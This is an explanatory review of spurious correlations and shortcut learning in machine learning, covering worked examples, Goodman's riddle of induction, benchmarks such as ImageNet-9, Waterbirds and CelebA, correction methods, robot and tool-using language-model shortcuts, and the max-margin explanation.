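# How Learned Systems Can Be Kept from Relying on Spurious Correlations

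## What spurious correlations are and why average accuracy hides them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not in the data the system is later used on. For example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a program trained on them can tell the animals apart fairly well from the colour of the ground alone. A program that does this will label a cow on a beach as a camel. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes an extreme test in which every cow is in a desert and every camel is in a meadow, and accuracy drops drastically.

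*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes an example from earlier work on chest X-rays at three American hospitals. A network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position helped the network predict how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each hospital here is an environment, or domain, meaning a part of the data that comes from one set of conditions.

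A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label, such as "cow". A learning algorithm picks this function from a hypothesis space, the set of predictors it can output. For a neural network of fixed design, each setting of the weights gives one predictor in that set. The usual method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on the training set, where the loss measures how bad each error is. This average doesn't depend on which part of the image the predictor used to get the right answer.

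### Core features, spurious features and groups

The formal condition is short. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, split the input into two parts and compare how each part is distributed, given the label, in training and at test time:

P_train(core | label) = P_test(core | label)

P_train(spurious | label) ≠ P_test(spurious | label)

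The shape of a bird is a core feature if waterbirds look the same in the training and test data. The background is a spurious feature if water lies behind most waterbirds in the training data but only half of them in the test data. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is accuracy on data from a different distribution than the training data. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) adds two restrictions to isolate the problem: the proportions of the labels stay the same, and so does the distribution of images within each combination of label and spurious attribute. Only how often each attribute occurs with each label can change, so the test data contain the same kinds of images in different proportions.

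In statistics, "spurious" describes a correlation without causation, so a correlation can be spurious in that sense but not in the sense used here. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon, so the brightness of the night predicts the tide quite well, even though altering the tide would not brighten the night. By the formal condition above, brightness is a good feature for predicting the tide as long as that relationship holds. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, describe three complementary definitions of a shortcut feature. It can be a feature that fails when the distribution shifts, one whose link to the label is non-causal, or one that small adversarial changes to the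 input can break. They observe that under all three definitions, a shortcut is easy to learn, and a network that learns nothing else has not solved the underlying task.

Which feature is spurious depends on the task as well as the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that someone sorting the same photographs by habitat would call the background relevant and the bird spurious. The survey also separates correlations by origin. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, so a representative sample will contain that correlation. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation is an accident of how the data was collected, and better sampling would remove it.

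To see whether a classifier relies on the background, we have to measure its accuracy on separate groups of examples. Each group holds all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. In a minority group, such as landbirds over water, the spurious feature points to the wrong label, and such groups are rare in training. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, describes it as the most common measure of robustness to spurious correlations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) justify using it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so a new mix of birds and backgrounds cannot bring it below the worst-group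 accuracy.

### Birds and backgrounds

Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and that the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Suppose also that the learner can read the bird's shape correctly only 90% of the time, because some birds are blurred or half hidden, and that for a given kind of bird, these errors are independent of the background. This gives four cases.

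| Background | Shape reading | Share of training images | Rule "go by background" | Rule "go by shape" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches the bird | correct | 85.5% | right | right |
| matches the bird | wrong | 9.5% | right | wrong |
| clashes with the bird | correct | 4.5% | wrong | right |
| clashes with the bird | wrong | 0.5% | wrong | wrong |

In the first and last rows the two cues point to the same answer, so the choice of rule matters only for the 14% of images where they disagree. If a picture has water in the background and a shape that reads as a landbird, the background alone gives odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, in favour of a waterbird, while the shape alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a landbird. Since the two cues are independent given the label, and the birds are equally common, the odds multiply to give 19 × 1/9, or about 2.1 to 1, in favour of a waterbird. The best guess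 therefore follows the background, and by symmetry it also does so when the background is land and the shape reads as a waterbird.

So the most accurate rule on the training distribution uses only the background and ignores the bird. Combining the two cues can't improve on it, because the shape reading never carries enough weight to change the answer. Going by background scores 95% in training, 50% on photographs with random backgrounds, which is no better than chance, and 0% on the minority groups. Going by shape scores 90% in all three settings.

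The average conceals this because the minority groups make up only 5% of the images, so getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by only five points. Out of 1,000 fresh photographs from the same source, the background rule gets 950 right, and all 50 errors fall in the two minority groups. The standard safeguard in machine learning is to compare candidate models on held-out data, but that makes matters worse here. The held-out images have the same matching backgrounds, so the comparison favours the background rule by five points. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) derives the same result for a small two-layer image network. Under the paper's assumptions, the network learns the spurious feature quickly and barely learns the core one, and its test accuracy equals the share of examples in which the spurious attribute matches the label. Trained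 networks show a milder form of the gap. Waterbirds is a photographic dataset of similar design, though *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) puts landbirds at about 77% of its training images. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy under ERM and 60.0% on the worst group.

ERM is working as intended when it learns the background rule. If future photographs come from the same source as the old ones, that rule is the better one, and removing the background lowers accuracy by five points. That loss is worth accepting only for someone who expects the link between birds and backgrounds to weaken. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) identifies the general condition, which is that when the core features are noisy, even the optimal model needs the spurious ones to reach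 its best accuracy. The default simulation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) deliberately creates this condition, with a noise variance of 100 for the core features and 1 for the spurious features.

### When the shape is perfectly legible

Now suppose the shape reading is always right. Classifying by shape then scores 100% in training and everywhere else, while classifying by background scores only 95%, because the cues disagree in 5% of the images and shape is right in all of them. In principle, training should select the shape rule, since the predictor with the fewest training errors is also the one the designer wanted.

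Classical learning theory gives a number of training examples after which any predictor that fits them all will, with high probability, do well on new data from the same distribution. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) extends this result to a different test distribution, where the number of examples needed depends on how much rarer an event can be in training than at test. Minority groups make up 5% of the training images and 50% of the images with random backgrounds, so the learner needs about ten times as many examples, plus a logarithmic factor. The number also grows with the richness of the hypothesis space, and for modern networks the space is far too large, and the samples far too few, for bounds of this type to give any useful guarantee.

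In practice ERM often fails even here. Nagarajan and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes that a linear boundary could separate perfectly, and added an artificial "background colour" with two values. They raised the share of training images whose colour matched the class from 50% towards 100%, then tested with the colours reversed. Test accuracy fell steadily as that share rose. Average training error cannot explain this result, because the colour predicted the training classes less accurately than the linear boundary did. The cause must lie in how training arrives at one solution among many.

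When the match is exactly 100%, the training set contains no minority groups, and both rules are perfect on every image from that source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from "structural" failures like the noisy-shape example, where the intended rule is less accurate. They experimented on production-grade systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Changing something as arbitrary as the random seed left held-out accuracy unchanged, but the resulting predictors behaved differently on tests of what they relied on.

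### Why training data cannot settle which rule is meant

More data of the same kind does not help. For example, Aaronson and colleagues imagine a neural network that learns to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. One predictor that fits the training set outputs the correct animal whatever the pixel's color. Another outputs the correct animal when the pixel is red and the opposite animal when it is yellow. A neural network can represent either about equally easily, and more red-pixel images cannot distinguish them because they agree on every such image. On images with a yellow pixel, the second predictor is always wrong.

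The pixel is harder to detect than the background. Because it never varied in training, it had no correlation with the label, and a search for suspicious correlations would miss it. Classical learning theory doesn't expose the problem either. Its guarantee covers new images from the training distribution, all of which have red pixels, and it holds for both predictors. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) proves a related limit for a learner that must decide which of two processes generated its data. The limit applies to any selection method computed on in-distribution data, including cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data). It loosens as the sample grows, provided the two processes differ somewhat within the training range. With the red pixel, they are identical within that range, so no sample from it is large enough to tell them apart.

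Nelson Goodman posed this puzzle in 1946 and later called it the new riddle of induction. Something is "grue" if it is green until some future date, say January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. As in the yellow pixel example, the evidence supports two rules equally well, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", even though they disagree about emeralds in 2030.

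Goodman argued that "grue" seems needlessly complicated to most people only because of their vocabulary. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until the date and green thereafter) as their basic colour words would define "green" as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards, and "green" would look contrived to them. Aaronson and colleagues make the same point about networks, arguing that one could set up a hypothesis space in which the flipping classifier was natural to express and the plain cat detector was complicated.

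The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates that project onto new cases and predicates that do not. The source of this distinction is disputed. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) offers an evolutionary account, in which green things strike people as alike because recognizing them was useful to their ancestors. This may well explain the preference but does not clearly justify it, since past usefulness is one more observation from before the date. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that learning needs an inductive bias, meaning structural assumptions about the data, and an underlying bias that neither experience nor evolution can teach. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that people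 who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and bad predictions, but acknowledges that complexity theory does not solve Goodman's riddle.

On any of these views, fit to the training data is not enough to determine which rule a system learns. Unless the designer supplies another criterion, accidents of training will determine the rule.

One way to supply it is to restrict the hypothesis space, for instance to predictors that depend on few features. A limit of one feature allows the plain cat detector but excludes the flipping classifier, which needs two. The same limit can't exclude classifying birds by background, however, because that uses only one feature, as does classifying them by shape.

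The other way is to require reuse, meaning that what the system learns must work unchanged in several contexts. Suppose two photographers each took half of the bird photographs, and the background matched the bird in 99% of one's pictures and 91% of the other's. The background still matches in 95% of all the pictures, as before, and within each collection it still predicts the label more accurately than the shape does. But its accuracy differs between the two collections while the shape's stays at 90%, so a learner that may keep only features with a stable relation to the label has reason to drop the background. This remedy also has a gap, because comparing the collections would reveal nothing about a red top-left pixel that both photographers' cameras produced in every frame.

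## How benchmarks measure reliance on backgrounds and other shortcuts

To find out whether either remedy works, researchers need test data that includes known cases where the spurious feature doesn't match the label. Some build such images themselves, which lets them decide how often each background appears with each label, but the images look artificial. Others sort real photographs by background and compare accuracy between the groups. These images look natural, but nobody knows exactly how strong the correlation was in the training data.

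### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and for years it was the standard training set for image classifiers. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used it to build a test set called ImageNet-9. They grouped some of its classes into nine coarse ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training images and 450 test images in each. They then cut the object out of each picture with a segmentation algorithm and pasted it onto the background of another picture, in three ways:

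- Mixed-Same takes the background from another picture of the same class, for example a dog on some other dog's lawn.
- Mixed-Rand takes it from a picture of a random class, so the background carries no information about the label.
- Mixed-Next takes it from the next class in a fixed order, so the background always points to the same wrong answer.

Further versions keep only the object, on black, or only the background. The main measure is the background gap:

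background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which lower accuracy by themselves, so the untouched photographs would make a poor baseline. Both mixed sets have these flaws, so subtracting one set's accuracy from the other's roughly cancels their effect. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the comparison more controlled by pairing pictures that contain the same cut-out at the same place and size, so that only the background differs within a pair.

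A classifier that ignored the object and always identified the class its background came from would score 100% on Mixed-Same, 11% on Mixed-Rand and 0% on Mixed-Next. Real backgrounds are much harder to match to a class. The table gives the test accuracies Xiao and colleagues measured after training a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on different versions of the data. The last column is computed from the others.

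| Trained on | Originals | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 20.2 points |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 23.0 points |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | −0.2 points |
| Backgrounds only | 49.1% | 45.8% | 17.1% | 11.5% | 28.7 points |

The network in the bottom row was trained on images without objects, yet it classifies almost half of the ordinary photographs correctly. Its gap is only 28.7 points, so the largest gap in practice seems to be closer to 30 points than 100. By that standard, the 20-point gap in the top row is large.

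For the networks of 2020, Xiao and colleagues reported gaps between accuracy on matching and random backgrounds of 13 to 22 points after training on a larger set of photographs from the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet. ResNet-50's gap was 14.3 points with nine-class training and 6.0 with ImageNet training. The two versions are almost equally accurate on random backgrounds, at 75.6% and 76.3%. The ImageNet version has a smaller gap mainly because it benefits less from matching backgrounds, where it scores 82.3% and the nine-class version scores 89.9%.

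Xiao and colleagues could not explain why ImageNet training has this effect. Splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding images of the same classes barely changed it. Among the ImageNet networks they tested, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally more accurate on every version of the test, including the pictures without objects, so they were also better at classifying pictures from the background alone. But accuracy on mismatched pictures rose faster with ImageNet accuracy, so the gap tended to shrink.

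In the same paper, 87.5% of the cut-out objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, since an object counts if just one of the many backgrounds searched has this effect. But the most misleading insect background alone made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

The other figure, about 35%, is the share of test images that the network needed the background to classify correctly. Xiao and colleagues counted an image if the network got the original right but failed when the same object was on a random background. This probably overstates the need for the background, because pasting alone lowers accuracy. In the top row of the table, accuracy is 12 points lower on Mixed-Same, where the background still matches, than on the originals.

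The original background misled the network in only about 3% of images, so on ordinary photographs the background helps far more often than it hurts. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also rely on context when an object is blurred or distorted. A large background gap is therefore not a fault in itself.

Of the methods tested, training on Mixed-Rand narrowed the gap the most. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 53.6% to 71.5%, but lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of this loss of almost 13 points seems to come from learning on pasted pictures, because a network trained on Mixed-Same, which can still use the background, also loses 11 points on the originals (second row of the table). Breaking the correlation seems to account for less than 2 points.

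Removing the object causes its own problems. In some of the background-only pictures, a black box covers the object, and the size of the box is a clue to what was there. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on background-only pictures, twice what guessing would give. Xiao and colleagues decided against filling the hole with a neural network, because it might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. *Corner Cases* (2025) used a neural network to paint objects out of ImageNet photographs, and reports that the backgrounds still contained cues that helped a classifier predict the label.

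### Planted correlations in digits, birds and faces

Colored MNIST is the simplest of the common benchmarks. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from handwritten digits in 2019 to test a training method called invariant risk minimization. They labelled each image by whether its digit is below five, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another, and 10% in the test data.

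A rule that uses only colour scores 85% in training, if the two environments are the same size, and 10% at test. A perfect reader of digits scores 75% everywhere, because of the flipped labels. As with the blurred birds, the shape is too weak a cue to change a prediction based on colour, so the most accurate rule on the pooled training data ignores the digit. A test score well above 75% is suspect, since a learner can reach it only by using the colour in reverse, and the training data provides no evidence for doing that.

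To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. Their second task is to tell whether the person in a portrait from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is blond. The spurious feature is gender, and the correlation was already in the data because very few of the men in the collection are blond. The training sets divide as follows.

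| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |

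In Waterbirds, as in the earlier worked example, backgrounds match the birds in 95% of training images and half of test images, so a rule that used only the background would get every minority image wrong. Ordinary training reached 60% accuracy on the worst group, so the network relied heavily on the background but not exclusively.

CelebA, which papers usually report alongside Waterbirds, works differently. The rule "women are blond and men are not" would be right for only 55% of the training images, while answering "not blond" every time would be right for 85%. Gender therefore can't replace hair colour as a predictor, but a classifier can use it to rule out "blond" for men. A classifier that reads women's hair correctly and never calls a man blond is right for 99.1% of the training images but for none of the blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy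 on average and 41.1% on the worst group. CelebA has only one minority group, whereas Waterbirds has two groups in which the background is wrong, so a method that works on Waterbirds may not work on CelebA.

### Photographs sorted by background

CounterAnimal, a benchmark from 2024, uses real wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. It splits each class into a group with a common background, such as polar bears on snow, and one with a less common background, such as polar bears on grass. The score is the drop in accuracy between the two groups. This score is not meaningful for a classifier that uses only the background, because such a classifier could not tell a polar bear on snow from an arctic fox on snow. The backgrounds were also chosen because CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, lost accuracy on them. A large drop for CLIP is therefore partly due to this choice, and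 comparing CLIP with other kinds of model on this benchmark is not quite fair.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that CounterAnimal's photographs differ in more than the background. The animal may also be smaller or facing another way, and CounterAnimal doesn't control for that. The paper's alternative, COVAR, takes 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes, which include airships and locomotives as well as animals. It places the object from each image on 20 synthetic backgrounds, making 33,000 pictures. Another part of the benchmark varies factors such as viewpoint and scale. COVAR regains the control that ImageNet-9 had, but also the risk that a classifier reacts to signs of editing.

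### Results on recent models

The best recent figures on ImageNet-9 come from *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which compares three ways of training an image encoder on captioned pictures. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. Two of the methods, InfoNCE and SigLIP, train the encoder to tell matching captions from mismatched ones. The third, LeVLJEPA, uses no mismatched pairs. All three encoders have the same design and pretraining data. The experiment freezes each encoder, trains a linear classifier on its features using the original ImageNet-9 photographs, and tests the classifier on the mixed versions.

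| Encoder | Originals | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 points |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 points |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 points |

The paper emphasizes that accuracy drops least for LeVLJEPA between the originals and Mixed-Rand (17.2 points, against 18.1 and 18.7), and says this is consistent with features that focus more on the object. But that drop includes the damage from pasting. The background gap, which excludes most of that damage, is slightly smaller for SigLIP than for LeVLJEPA. LeVLJEPA is the most accurate of the three models on every version of the images, but these numbers are weak evidence that it depends less on backgrounds.

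All three gaps are a little below the 13 to 22 points of the nine-class networks of 2020, and well above the 6.0 points of the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The linear classifier learned from photographs with their usual backgrounds, so its training favored using any background information in the features. The encoders are also small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

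Other recent studies also use ImageNet-9. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) covers 24 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and another 48 fine-tuned on four versions of the dataset to vary how much they depend on backgrounds. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added watermarks to see what happens when two shortcuts compete. They trained networks on objects alone, or on objects with backgrounds, watermarks or both, and then tested them with misleading backgrounds, watermarks or both. Networks trained with backgrounds alone did worst, and those trained with watermarks alone did fairly well. Networks trained with both fell in between, so adding watermarks to the training pictures made the networks less dependent on backgrounds. Conversely, repairing a classifier by removing a weak shortcut may make it rely more on a strong one.

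Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are harder to test because their training data is so broad that nobody can list the correlations in it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticizes the usual benchmarks for reporting one overall score without separating answers based on the object from those based on its surroundings.

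*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) builds its benchmark from questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly on existing benchmarks. The researchers kept the errors that seemed to come from a spurious correlation and checked them on synthetic images. The resulting benchmark has 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 types of correlation, with one realistic question and ten synthetic ones for each type. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly.

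That figure is low partly because the set grew out of questions that a leading model had failed, and it describes models that are more than a year old. It doesn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%. According to the paper, this suggests that what a model learns from many different spurious patterns carries over to new ones.

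### Who gets to see the groups

Every method against shortcuts has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of training steps, and researchers usually choose them by accuracy on validation data. If the validation images resemble the training images, choosing by overall accuracy favours models that use the shortcut. If the validation images have group labels, researchers can instead choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy. A method described as needing no group labels in training may still need them for tuning.

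Waterbirds provides even more information through its validation set, which, like its test set, shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. A classifier that uses only the background scores just 50% there, so overall accuracy is enough to detect it. Building such a set for a new problem would require knowing the spurious feature.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens without this help. They set up five image tasks and trained a small network, ResNet-18, from scratch on each. For four of the tasks they made a symmetric version, in which the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images, and an asymmetric version, in which only one group is rare. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, of which 8 training and 2 validation images are in each minority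 group. The fifth task, Follicles, is a medical dataset of 1,507 images, which they used unchanged. The table shows the networks' results before any correction, using the symmetric version of the first four tasks.

| Task | Spurious feature | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy, average of groups | Test accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: is the small square bright? | brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
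| CelebA Smiling: is the person smiling? | opacity of an added watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| CelebA Blond: is the person blond? | gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Camelyon17: does the tissue contain cancer? | colour cast of the hospital's images | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Follicles: has the ovarian follicle begun to grow? | size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

In the first four tasks, a network that used only the shortcut would score 98% on validation data, 50% averaged over the groups and 0% on the worst group. The networks for Squares, Smiling and Camelyon17 come close to those scores. In Follicles, calling every large follicle "growing" would be right for 82% of the images. The networks relied less on gender than on a watermark or a brightness level. Delzer and Bender attribute this to gender being a more complex feature.

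They then applied five corrections to the same networks. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) gives more weight to groups with high loss. Two methods from explainable AI, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction by projection, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network's sensitivity to it. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters images until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then identifies the altered images whose true class hasn't changed, and these go into the training set with their correct labels.

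CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine comparisons and the second highest in two. On symmetric Squares, it raised the average from 51.1% to 94.5%, while DFR reached 52.1%. But on asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not improve the average, and DFR had the highest.

The ranking should be discounted somewhat. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, a stand-in for a human expert, so CFKD had access to knowledge that the other methods lacked. Bender had also helped develop CFKD. DFR, meanwhile, was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on fresh images, but here it had to reuse 8 per group from the original training set. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, so there was almost no error left to learn from.

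All the methods except CFKD need group labels, which Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain automatically. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the network and groups similar heatmaps, in the hope that each cluster corresponds to one decision rule. It worked reliably only on Squares. On the symmetric Smiling task, only 6 of the 30 images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. On CelebA Blond it often sorted people by background colour instead of gender, and on Camelyon17 it picked out images with a black bar across them. Both may well be real shortcuts, which would make the tool more useful than its score indicates. But even the usable clusters mostly came from people who drew boundaries by hand on a plot and knew what they were looking for.

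The small validation set was as serious a problem as the missing labels. With two images in a minority group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a network that is right on half of such cases will score 100% a quarter of the time. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC reached 79.6% with the true group labels and 86.8% with labels from SpRAy, although by the study's figures the two sets of labels differ for only about 3 images in 1,000. A seven-point difference between methods could easily be this kind of noise.

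Test sets can also have few examples of the minority group. The CelebA Blond test set has only 165 such images, so when DFR lowered worst-group accuracy on the symmetric version from 38.2% to 35.8%, the difference was four images.

### Shortcuts in the choice of an action

The same tests work for systems that act. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a robot controller on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own instruction and camera position. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the robot carried out the first instruction, because it had learned to rely on the camera view and ignore the words.

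Nobody has to plant such a correlation. Large robot datasets combine collections from many laboratories, each with its own cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues work out a simple case with two equally large collections that share no viewpoints and no tasks, and in which viewpoint and task are independent within each collection. The strength of the correlation in the combined data, measured as normalized mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

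4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the collections, in bits of entropy. If each collection has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the value falls to one third. So pooling can create a spurious correlation that is absent from every collection taken alone.

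Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, looked for shortcuts in a language model that can search the web or run Python code. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each run they added a meaningless cue to all the factual questions, such as a line that looks like a reference to a web index. They then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the cue.

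On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the web-index line raised the share of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed, at 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it, because the model could run a needless search and still solve the problem. An evaluation that checked only the answers would have missed the shortcut. Another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, raised search calls by 9.5 points on the same problems and lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

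The reverse experiment, which added code-like cues to the mathematics problems, produced no clear increase in needless Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can link a cue only to a tool it has learned to use well. During training, the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

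When they weakened the correlation for the answer-tag cue, the increase in searches on the harder mathematics set fell from 21.7 points at a 100% match to about 12 at 90% and 80%, and to zero at 70%. This looks like a threshold, whereas the digit classifiers of Nagarajan and colleagues got steadily worse as the correlation rose. But each condition had only one training run of 30 steps, so it is uncertain exactly where the threshold lies, and perhaps whether there is one.

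The shortcut almost disappeared when Yang and colleagues changed the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by half the amount given for a correct answer. The judge's instructions lead it to reject any web search on a mathematics problem, even if the query is sensible, so the designers supplied the criterion that the training data lacked.

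## Why training favours easy features, and how model size and regularization matter

The digit classifiers of Nagarajan and colleagues relied on colour even though the digits alone separated the two classes perfectly. To explain why, we have to look at how neural networks are trained. They learn by gradient descent, which starts from small random weights and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of these steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in common use, computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set.

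### The margin argument

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score and predicts the label from its sign. If some linear rule separates the training classes, gradient descent on the usual losses gradually moves towards the maximum-margin classifier. This is the rule whose weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) among all those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label.

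Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each bird photograph, a shape reading and a background value, each positive when it indicates the correct bird. If every shape reading is 1, a shape weight of 1 and a background weight of 0 give every image a score of 1. Adding background weight would raise the scores of images with matching backgrounds and lower the others by the same amount, so the shape weight would have to grow to keep their scores at 1. The maximum-margin classifier therefore ignores the background, whether images with mismatched backgrounds make up 40% of the training set or 0.4%.

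This changes when the bird's shape is harder to read in some images than in others. Suppose 950 training images have matching backgrounds and 50 have clashing ones. The hardest of the 950 has a shape reading of 0.2 and the hardest of the 50 has 0.8, because a small sample is less likely to include a badly blurred bird. Every reading is positive, so shape still predicts the label perfectly. The table compares the best rule that uses shape alone with the maximum-margin rule.

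| Image | Shape reading | Background | Score with weights 5 (shape) and 0 | Score with weights 2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest training image, matching background | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardest training image, clashing background | 0.8 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| New image, clashing background | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |

Both rules classify all 1,000 training images correctly, but the first has a norm of 5 and the second a norm of about 2.1. The second norm is smaller because that rule relies on the background for the blurred majority images instead of multiplying a faint shape reading by five. As the last row shows, this reliance makes it misclassify a bird no blurrier than one in the training set. The effect depends on the size of the background values. If they were ten times smaller, the best weights would be 4 and 2, the background would contribute only 0.2 to the score, and the rule would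 classify the new image correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues found that real images have this geometry. The norm needed to separate two classes of digits grows with the number of training images, and the same holds for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They suspect that larger samples simply contain harder cases, but they take the growth as given. From it they derive limits on the background weight for a family of easy tasks, in which the core features predict the label perfectly and the spurious feature takes the values 1 and −1:

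1 − 2√q ≤ background weight ≤ 1/q − 1

Here q is the norm needed to separate the minority images by core features alone, divided by the norm needed to separate all the images that way. If q is 0.01, the background weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the background lowers the score by at least 1.6, which is enough to change the answer for any image near the margin. If q is close to 1, the weight must be close to zero.

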